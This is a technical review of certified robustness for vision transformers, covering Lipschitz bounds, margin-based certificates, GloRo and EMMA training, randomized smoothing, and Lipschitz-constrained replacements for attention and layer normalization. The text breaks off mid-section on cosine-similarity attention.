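# Certified and Lipschitz-constrained training of vision transformers

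## Robustness certificates and the parts of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly mixes the vectors in attention layers before it assigns a class. Like other image classifiers, it can misclassify an image that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. Certified training tries to rule this out by giving each prediction a distance, with a proof that no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the predicted class.

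One way to get such a proof is to control the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. This works fairly well for convolutional networks, an older family of image classifiers built from small sliding filters, but transformers have lagged behind. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this research, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say they know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

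### Adversarial examples and certified accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to see could alter a network's prediction on a test image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The change has to be computed, since random noise of the same size rarely has the effect. Networks with different layers or training data often misclassified the same altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

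Researchers measure the size of a change, or perturbation, in one of two ways. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation over all pixel values. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Many early defences did well against the attacks of their day but failed against later ones. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recount in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* how Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a prominent early method, and how Athalye and colleagues showed that many defences accepted at a major 2018 conference gave inadequate protection, soon after the conference announced its acceptances. Part of the problem is that an unsuccessful attack shows only that this particular search found no vulnerable point, not that none exists. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, has the same limitation. It aims to minimize the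 worst loss within a small ball around each image, but the attack only approximates that worst case, so the true worst loss may be higher than the one training minimized.

A certificate bounds the effect of every perturbation up to a given size at once. The certified radius of an image is a distance below which the prediction provably cannot change. This guarantees stability but not correctness, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a large certified radius there. The usual metric is therefore certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are provably robust at ε. Papers also call it certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified robust accuracy (VRA). It is a lower bound on the network's real robust accuracy, because some images may be robust without the method being able to prove it.

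Most papers report results on the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold 32 × 32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes, Tiny-ImageNet holds 64 × 64 images in 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, usually at 224 × 224. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard l2 radius on the first three is 36/255, or about 0.141. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports ImageNet results at 36/255 and at 1, the radius common in work on randomized smoothing.

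These are small changes. An l2 length of 36/255 can move one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 0.65 of a step each. A radius of 1 on ImageNet, spread over 150,528 values, comes to nearly the same amount per value, while 36/255 on ImageNet is under a tenth of a step. Work that propagates bounds through the network mostly uses l-infinity radii, typically a few brightness steps or less on colour images. Its results are not directly comparable with l2 results, because moving every value of a CIFAR image by one step has an l2 length of 55/255.

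Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained without extra data in *LipNeXt* has an ordinary accuracy of 85.0%. Its certified accuracy is 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

### From margin to radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores, $y$ the predicted class, and $M$ the margin between the score of $y$ and the next-highest score. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the l2 norm, a perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

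How much of the margin can a movement of that length use up? The worst movement lowers the winner's score and raises one rival's score by the same amount $a$. Its length is $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and it closes the gap by $2a$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the length. So after the perturbation the gap is still at least $M - \sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$, and the prediction holds for every $\delta$ shorter than

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

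Tsuzuku and colleagues stated this result for neural networks in 2018, and it underlies nearly all later Lipschitz-based work. The $\sqrt{2}$ becomes 2 when both input and output distances are measured in the l-infinity norm.

For an image with a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354 if $L = 1$, so the image is certified at 36/255 (0.141). If $L = 12$, the radius is 0.029 and the image is not certified at 36/255, though the prediction may be just as stable. At this margin, certification at 36/255 requires $L$ to be at most about 2.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the radius, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, and both grow tenfold.

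Computing the exact $L$ of a deep network is hard, so researchers bound it layer by layer. If one function magnifies changes by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, applying both in sequence magnifies them by at most $L_1L_2$. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. Convolutions are linear too, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

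The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it is often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In general, the product is accurate only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the layerwise bound was about 40 times the Lipschitz constant they estimated by searching for steep gradients. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of 40 makes every certified radius 40 times smaller.

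Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this mismatch. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network at any depth. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm does not achieve this. In the example above, each layer would then keep one coordinate and shrink the other to a quarter, so the two layers together would shrink everything to a quarter while the bound stayed at 1. The margins would shrink as well, with no gain in the certificate to make up for it. Designers of such networks also tend to replace ReLU, which loses length whenever it zeroes a negative value, with activations such as sorting values in pairs or taking absolute values. There is some evidence that training itself favours orthogonality. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues note that several layer designs that guarantee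 only a constant of at most 1 end up nearly orthogonal after training.

### Training for margin

A network with $L = 1$ and tiny margins has valid certificates, but their radii are too small to be useful, so the training objective must also reward large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the first such objective, which adds $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ to the score of every wrong class before computing the classification loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class would still score highest under the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. Because the bound on $L$ is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or lowering $L$.

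GloRo, the method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, moves the certificate into the classifier itself. It adds one artificial class, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If $j$ is the predicted class and $K_{ji}$ bounds how fast the gap between classes $j$ and $i$ can change, the score of the extra class is

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq j}\,\{f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\}.$$

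The score of the extra class ⊥ is the highest that any rival could reach, relative to the winner, after a perturbation of size ε. If the winning class beats ⊥, the prediction is certified. With a winning score of 1.0, a runner-up at 0.5, ε = 36/255 and the general bound $K_{ji} = \sqrt{2}L$, ⊥ scores 0.70 when $L = 1$, and the network predicts as usual. When $L = 12$, ⊥ scores 2.90 and the network abstains. Training uses a standard loss, with a zero appended to each label because ⊥ is never the right answer.

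GloRo uses one global Lipschitz constant for all inputs, so it needs only one computation of the constant for all test images. A local constant, valid only near one image, could be much smaller. However, Leino and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points that a network can certify with local constants, some other network can certify the same points with its global constant. They acknowledge that the proof does not show whether training can find that network.

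The single extra class becomes inefficient when there are many real ones. The loss pushes away only the current runner-up, and another class may take its place by the next pass through the data. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, measured how often this happens. Early in training the runner-up changed between passes for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, against about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their remedy, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, handicaps all the wrong classes at once. With $y$ now the correct class,

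$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(f_y)}{\sum_i \exp(f_i + \tilde\varepsilon_i K_{yi})}, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i = \text{the current radius against class } i, \text{ clipped to } [0, \varepsilon].$$

The current radius against class $i$ is $(f_y - f_i)/K_{yi}$. If the network ranks class $i$ above the correct one, the clipped value is 0 and the term is ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the network to classify the image correctly first. If the answer is right but the radius is below ε, the handicap lifts class $i$ to a tie with the correct class. The handicap stops growing once the radius exceeds ε, so training does not focus on images that are already safe. The optimizer must treat $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a constant, since otherwise the tie would cancel $f_i$ out of the loss.

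EMMA's gain over the best earlier GloRo loss was negligible on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits the explanation about the number of classes. It changes only the training, and certification still uses the ⊥ class.

All of this assumes that the computed $L$ is an upper bound. The power method, the usual quick way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

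### Bound propagation and randomized smoothing

Bound propagation keeps more detail than a Lipschitz constant, which summarizes a whole network in one number. It starts with lower and upper limits on each pixel that cover all permitted inputs, then computes limits for every value in each successive layer, up to the class scores. The image is certified if the lower limit on the correct class's lead over each other class is positive. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is fast because it carries only the two limits, but it does not track how values depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear step between two linear functions of the input. It gives the correct answer of 0 here, but takes more time and memory. Exact verification is impractical for large networks because complete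 verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Attention is difficult for both IBP and linear relaxation because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other.

Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how one uses it. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies all of them and takes the majority vote. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes under noise, the certified l2 radius is

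$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and only two classes in contention, a radius of 1 requires the winner to take 97.7% of the votes. No assumption about the base classifier enters, so the method suits pretrained transformers as well as anything else.

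Smoothing relies on estimated vote probabilities, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes 100,000 extra runs of the network per image. Most smoothing papers of the time therefore tested on 500 ImageNet images, while the Lipschitz method in Hu and colleagues' paper certified all 50,000 validation images in under a minute.

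### Inside a vision transformer

The Lipschitz approach requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every part of the network. A common vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, which a linear map turns into a vector called a token. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure, each consisting of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and a final linear layer computes the class scores.

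In the attention block, three learned matrices turn every token into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token and divides by the square root of the key length. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and rescales them to positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, with one token per row of $x$,

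$$\mathrm{Attention}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right)V, \qquad Q = xW_Q,\; K = xW_K,\; V = xW_V.$$

Real models run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and join their outputs. Attention is the only place where patches exchange information. The feed-forward block treats each token separately, with a linear map, a smooth activation called GELU and a second linear map.

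Layer normalization and residual connections also keep deep stacks trainable. Layer normalization subtracts each token's mean from its entries and divides the result by the token's standard deviation. A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$, giving $x + g(x)$.

The table gives the l2 Lipschitz constant of each part. The values for softmax and GELU come from *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which corrects a value of 1 that earlier papers gave for softmax.

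| Part | Lipschitz constant over all inputs |
|---|---|
| Patch map, final linear layer | Finite: spectral norm of the matrix |
| Position vectors | 1, since they only add a constant |
| Softmax alone | 1/2 |
| Dot-product attention as a whole | None |
| Layer normalization | None |
| GELU | About 1.13 |
| Feed-forward block | At most 1.13 times the product of two spectral norms |
| Residual connection around a block with constant $K$ | At most $1 + K$, and none if the block has none |

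The formula $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ requires a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, which layer normalization and attention lack. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Sources disagree about why attention has no finite constant. Hu and colleagues attributed this to the softmax in 2023, while Brau and colleagues attribute it to the product of queries and keys, both of which depend on the input. The second explanation is better, because softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2.

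Because pixel values are bounded, a transformer has finite local Lipschitz constants, but the known bounds for attention grow with the number and size of the tokens.

The residual connections also make the Lipschitz bound much larger. Adding a residual connection to a block with constant $K$ gives a bound of $1 + K$, and twelve transformer layers contain 24 of these connections. If every block had a constant of exactly 1, the product rule would give $2^{24}$, about 17 million, and a certificate at 36/255 would need a margin above three million. Hu and colleagues point out that $1 + K$ is tight only if the block's output points the same way as its input where the stretching is greatest, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Replacing only the attention and the normalization would make the bound finite but still too large to certify anything.

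## Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, and the distance-based repair

An attention layer multiplies the tokens by each other to get scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that there is no limit to how strongly such a layer can magnify a change in its input. They also proposed L2 attention, which computes scores from the distances between tokens and does have a limit. That limit grows with the number of tokens, and at the token counts of ordinary vision transformers it is far too large to be useful in a certificate.

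### A counterexample with three tokens

Take three tokens that are single numbers, $t$, $c$ and $-c$, and set every weight matrix to 1. The scores of the first token are $t^2$, $ct$ and $-ct$, so its output is

$$f_1(t) = \frac{t\,e^{t^2} + c\,e^{ct} - c\,e^{-ct}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ct} + e^{-ct}}.$$

At $t = 0$ all the scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 1/3, and the output is 0. For $t$ close to 0 the numerator is about $t + 2c^2t$ and the denominator about 3. The first output therefore changes with the first token at the rate

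$$\frac{1 + 2c^2}{3},$$

which is 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$. Any proposed Lipschitz constant fails once $c$ is large enough. The effect is not confined to infinitesimal changes either. With $c = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5.

The factor $c^2$ comes from two multiplications by $c$. The score between the first token and the token $c$ is $ct$, which changes at rate $c$ as $t$ changes. Softmax turns the scores into weights and can only dampen this change. The layer then multiplies the weights by values of size $c$, which contributes the second factor.

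The general proof works with the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its norm at a point is the greatest rate at which the output can change there, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all inputs. For one-dimensional tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $P_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and let $a$ be the product of the query and key weights. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to token $i$ is

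$$J_{ii} = a\,\mathrm{Var}_i + a\,P_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i - m_i) + P_{ii},$$

where $m_i$ and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ are the mean and variance of the tokens under the weights $P_{i1}, \dots, P_{in}$. Now set $x_i = 0$. All of token $i$'s scores become 0, so every weight is $1/n$ wherever the other tokens are, and the derivative reduces to $a\,\mathrm{Var}_i + 1/n$. Moving the other tokens further apart makes the variance, and with it the derivative, as large as one likes. The norm of a matrix is at least as large as any single entry, for every lp norm with $p$ from 1 to infinity, so the choice of norm does not help. For tokens that are vectors, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance.

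Adding constant bias terms to the queries and keys does not help in general. If the query matrix has full rank, some token still has a query of zero, and the same argument applies to that token. Kim and colleagues checked the result numerically by searching for inputs that maximize the Jacobian norm of a trained dot-product layer. The norm kept rising for as long as the search ran.

The softmax constant of 1/2 follows from its Jacobian, which at weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/2, and the largest such row sum bounds the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved the value 1/2 for all lp norms and checked it on attention layers from a vision transformer and two language models. Softmax comes closest to 1/2 when two tokens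 share nearly all the weight equally. Using 1/2 instead of the older value of 1 halves the softmax factor in any bound on attention but doesn't change the products in attention. The halving can matter in a deep network, where twelve halvings give a factor of 4,096.

### Scores from distances

L2 attention keeps the softmax and the weighted average but changes how it scores a pair of tokens. Let $D$ be the dimension of each token and $H$ the number of heads, so each head works with $D/H$ numbers per token. One head computes its output as follows.

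1. It maps each token $x_i$ to a shorter vector $x_i^\top W_Q$. The same matrix serves for queries and keys, so $W_K = W_Q$.
2. It scores each pair by the negative squared distance between these vectors, $-\|x_i^\top W_Q - x_j^\top W_Q\|^2/\sqrt{D/H}$.
3. It applies softmax to the scores of each token, so that near tokens get large weights and far tokens get very small ones.
4. It averages the tokens under these weights, then multiplies the result by $A = W_QW_Q^\top/\sqrt{D/H}$ and by the value matrix. The multiplication by $A$ is there to make the proof work.

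In the example with tokens 0, $c$ and $-c$ and all weights equal to 1, the first output now changes with the first token at the rate $(1 + 4c^2e^{-c^2})/(1 + 2e^{-c^2})$. This rate peaks at about 1.65, near $c = 1.35$, and falls towards 1 as $c$ grows. At $c = 10$ it equals 1 to dozens of decimal places.

The squared distance on its own is not Lipschitz, since it changes faster the further apart the tokens are. The exponential in the softmax limits how fast the layer's output can change, because the weight of a distant token shrinks faster than its squared distance grows. A token's distance to itself is always 0, so its own score is the highest, and the other tokens can only pull the average away from it if there are many of them at a moderate distance. Kim and colleagues computed the exact maximum of the mean squared distance from a token to the others, weighted by attention. It is $\phi^{-1}(n-1)$,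 where $\phi(x) = x\,e^{x+1}$. For 196 tokens the maximum is 3.13, reached when the other 195 tokens all lie about 2.03 away, measured after the scaling used in the score. This maximum grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$.

This argument requires queries and keys to share one matrix. Suppose instead that the query matrix doubles a token and the key matrix leaves it unchanged. For the tokens 10 and 30, the first token's query is 20 and the two keys are 10 and 30, which are equally far from it. Both tokens get half of the weight, although they are 20 apart, and the first output changes with the second token at a rate of −99.5. Scaling both tokens up makes this rate arbitrarily large in magnitude. Ordinary pretrained transformers have separate query and key matrices, which makes them harder to convert to L2 attention.

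With the matrix shared, the l2 Lipschitz constant of the whole multi-head layer is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{D/H}}\left(4\phi^{-1}(n-1) + 1\right)\sqrt{\sum_h \|W_{Q,h}\|^2\,\|W_{V,h}\|^2}\;\|W_O\|,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $W_O$ is the matrix that combines them and $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm. The bound grows on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$. In the l-infinity norm the corresponding bound grows only like $\log n$.

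The table gives the l2 bound for three common token counts. A 32 × 32 image split into 4 × 4 patches has 64 tokens, and a 224 × 224 image has 196 tokens with 16 × 16 patches or 256 with 14 × 14 patches. The last column assumes 12 heads of dimension 64 and that all spectral norms equal 1.

| Tokens $n$ | $\phi^{-1}(n-1)$ | $\sqrt{n}\,(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1)$ | Bound for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.31 | 82 | 35 |
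| 196 | 3.13 | 189 | 82 |
| 256 | 3.34 | 230 | 99 |

With a Lipschitz constant of 82 for a single attention layer and 1 for everything else in the network, certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of 16.4. With residual connections, twelve such layers would bring the product bound to $83^{12}$, or about $10^{23}$.

Some of the $\sqrt{n}$ factor may be slack in the proof, which bounds each output token separately and then combines the bounds as if a single input change were the worst case for every token. Kim and colleagues searched for bad inputs to a one-dimensional L2 layer and found a constant that appeared to grow like $\log n$. They treat this as inconclusive because the search is difficult and may have missed worse inputs. For the l-infinity norm, their search with 100 to 1,000 tokens found growth that closely matched the slope of the bound. The l2 bound may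 therefore have room to improve, perhaps by most of the factor of 14 that $\sqrt{n}$ contributes at 196 tokens, but relying on that improvement would require a proof.

### What the repair cost

Kim and colleagues applied their layer to invertibility and did not certify any classifier. If a block $g$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, then $x + g(x)$ is invertible, which is useful in some generative models. They tested the layer on character-level language modelling with the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured negative log-likelihood on held-out text, where lower is better.

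The experiments changed one thing at a time. Replacing dot products with distances made almost no difference to the loss. Using the same matrix for queries and keys made it slightly worse, and doubling that matrix's width to restore the lost parameters did not help, so the restriction seems to be the cause. Dividing each attention layer's output by its Lipschitz bound, which forces the layer's constant to at most 1, raised the loss more. The table gives the best test loss with all models trained at a fixed learning rate.

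| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention, shared matrix | L2 attention divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

Adding layers recovers most of the lost performance. The divided version reached 1.029 with 16 layers, compared with 1.017 for the best dot-product model, which had 8 layers. L2 attention also trained stably at depths where dot-product attention did not, and took about the same time per epoch.

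These results are encouraging for L2 attention as a layer, but they are weak evidence about certification. The loss measures how well a model predicts text. It does not reward margins or limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The divided models used the l-infinity bound because it is tighter, but that bound does not give the constant of 1 in the l2 norm that most image certificates need. Even a constant of 1 per block is not enough in a network with residual connections.

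### Bounds for tokens of limited size

The counterexample relies on tokens of unlimited size, which real networks do not have. Layer normalization places every token on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters. Another option is therefore to keep dot-product attention and bound its Lipschitz constant over tokens of length at most $R$. Kim and colleagues considered this but noted that the constant may still be very large, that each layer's permitted range depends on the layers before it, and that forcing the tokens into a fixed range with a saturating function can stop gradients from flowing.

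Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out such a bound. For a single head with $A = W_KW_Q^\top/\sqrt{d_K}$ and $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

For large $R$, the dot-product bound grows like $R^2\sqrt{n}$, where the $R^2$ matches the $c^2$ of the three-token example. L2 attention replaces the $R^2$ with a factor of $\log n$. With 196 tokens and $\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$, the L2 bound for one head is 189, and the dot-product bound exceeds it once token lengths can exceed about 2. A normalized token of 768 numbers has a length of about 28 if the learned scales are 1.

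Castin and colleagues also proved that the $\sqrt{n}$ is real. If the value matrix is the identity, some input within the permitted range has a constant of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. In the language models BERT and GPT-2 they found $R^2\gamma$ between roughly 100 and 1,000, so the exponential term vanishes and the lower bound is simply $\sqrt{n-1}$. For 196 tokens that is about 14. At $R^2\|A\| = 100$ the upper bound is about 4,850. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two, and a certificate has to use the upper one.

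On text passages, the constant of BERT's and GPT-2's attention layers grew like $n^{1/4}$, compared with $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs constructed to be difficult. If all tokens are identical, the constant is 1 at any length. Castin and colleagues also showed that for a fixed number of very long tokens, the rate of change at almost every input stays below a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ that no longer depends on $R$. The exceptions include inputs like 0, $c$ and $-c$, where the first token's scores are exactly tied. Such inputs are rare, but an attacker can search for them, and a certificate must cover any that lie within its radius.

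### When a local bound gives a certificate

Since typical inputs are much better than the worst ones, it is tempting to bound the constant near one particular image. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound of this kind that uses the attention weights themselves. With $X$ the matrix of tokens, $P$ the matrix of weights and $\mathcal{M}(P_i)$ the softmax Jacobian for token $i$, the Jacobian of one head satisfies

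$$\|J(X)\| \le \|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|\mathcal{M}(P_i)\|\right).$$

The last factor is at most 1/2, and often much less. It is close to zero when a token gives nearly all its weight to one other token or spreads its weight evenly over many. They proved that it is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights, which takes little computation to evaluate. Over the attention maps of a large vision transformer on ImageNet images, this estimate averaged 3.5% above the exact value, while the estimate Nair used, $2p_1(1-p_1)$, was 85% above it. They report that the full bound is tighter than earlier ones, including that of Castin and colleagues, on several vision models.

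For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the formula gives about 134, which is twice the true value of 67 and holds only at those tokens. The bound of Castin and colleagues gives 625, but it holds for every set of three tokens with norm at most 10.

The difference determines whether the number can support a certificate. Suppose the first token changes from 0 to 1, so that the tokens are 1, 10 and −10. The first token now gives almost all its weight to the token 10, the softmax is saturated, and the formula gives about 1.5. A radius computed from that number would be valid only if moving the first token by 1 moved the output by at most 1.5. But moving it back to 0 moves the first output from about 10 to 0, because the layer's rate of change rises to 67 along the way.

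A local constant gives a valid certificate only if it holds at every input in a ball around the image. If $L_\rho$ bounds the network's Jacobian norm everywhere within distance $\rho$, the straight line from the image to any perturbed copy in the ball stays inside it, and the prediction is safe for every perturbation shorter than

$$\min\left(\rho,\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L_\rho}\right).$$

With a margin of 0.5, $L_\rho = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the second term is 0.177, but the certified radius is only 0.1 because the bound applies only within that distance.

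Yudin and colleagues state their result at a point and note that it extends by continuity to some neighbourhood. Continuity does not determine the neighbourhood's size, and the example shows that it can be small. Replacing each factor in the formula with its worst value over all token matrices within distance $\rho$ of $X$ gives $\|W_V\|(\sqrt{n} + \|A\|(\|X\|+\rho)^2)$, which is valid throughout that ball. For the tokens 1, 10 and −10 with $\rho = 1$, this bound is about 232. It discards all the information about the attention weights that made the original bound tight. A better version would have to bound how far the weights can move within the ball, which is a form of bound propagation.

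Yudin and colleagues use their bound to train models rather than to certify them. They add a penalty on the softmax Jacobian to the training loss, and report that it lowers the norm of the whole model's Jacobian and improves results under adversarial attack on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. These results are useful evidence about how the model behaves, but it could still fail against attacks that weren't tested.

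In a deep network, the ball also has to be tracked from layer to layer. If the first layers can magnify a change tenfold, an image perturbation of 0.141 may become a change of 1.41 in the tokens at a later attention layer, and that layer's bound must hold over the larger ball. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) builds this tracking into its design. Its layer subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of the attention output from each token and uses the same matrix $A$ for scores and values. With the context held fixed, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in a token if $\eta$ is at most $2/\max\|Ay\|^2$ over all the tokens $y$ that can reach the layer. Each layer therefore needs its own limit on $\eta$, computed from the previous layer's range.

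With tokens of length up to 10 and $A$ equal to the identity, $\eta$ can be at most 0.02, so a layer can move a token by at most 0.2. The constant of 1 also applies only when one token changes and its context (the tokens it attends to) stays fixed. Perturbing an image changes both, and for changes to the context Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists, which depends on the token range and the depth.

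## Rebuilding every transformer part to be Lipschitz

L2 attention gives one layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs a usable bound for the whole network, including its layer normalization and residual connections. Two groups tried to address this gap. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced four components of vision transformers to make training more stable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, designed an attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to certify predictions.

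### Layer normalization and CenterNorm

Transformers often become unstable in the first steps of training. The usual remedy is warmup, which starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually. Qi and colleagues argue that the instability comes from parts with no Lipschitz constant, with layer normalization as their clearest example.

Let $y$ be a token $x$ after subtracting the mean of its $D$ entries. Layer normalization returns $y/\mathrm{Std}(y)$, followed by a learned scale and shift. Without the scale and shift, its Jacobian is

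$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Std}(y)}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)\left(I - \frac{yy^\top}{\|y\|^2}\right).$$

The two brackets remove changes that add the same amount to every entry or only rescale $y$, because the normalization cancels both. The normalization multiplies any other small change by $1/\mathrm{Std}(y)$, which is 100 for a token with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 10,000 for one with 0.0001. This factor grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

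Implementations divide by $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)+\epsilon}$ with a small constant $\epsilon$, which caps the factor at $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This explains why papers seem to disagree about whether layer normalization is Lipschitz. Qi and colleagues say it is not, while *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats it as Lipschitz. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas and derives a finite constant for the one with $\epsilon$. The difference hardly matters for certification because the finite bound is so large. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a common setting, the cap is 1,000. A network with 24 residual branches, each with one such normalization and a constant of 1 for everything else, would have a product bound of about $10^{72}$.

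CenterNorm, the replacement in LipsFormer, keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

$$\mathrm{CN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{D}{D-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)x + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is a linear map plus a constant, with a Lipschitz constant of $D/(D-1)$ when $\gamma = 1$. Qi and colleagues round this to 1 because $D$ is large. A certificate could not afford the rounding. Their smallest model based on the CSwin Transformer has 25 blocks with two CenterNorms each and token widths from 64 to 512, and the rounded-off factors multiply to about 1.26.

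### Attention from cosines

L2 attention requires queries and keys to share a matrix. Scaled cosine similarity attention, the LipsFormer version, lets the matrices differ and instead shrinks every query, key and value to a length of at most 1:

$$q_i = \frac{W_Q^\top x_i}{\sqrt{\|W_Q^\top x_i\|^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{output} = \nu\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tau QK^\top)\,V.$$

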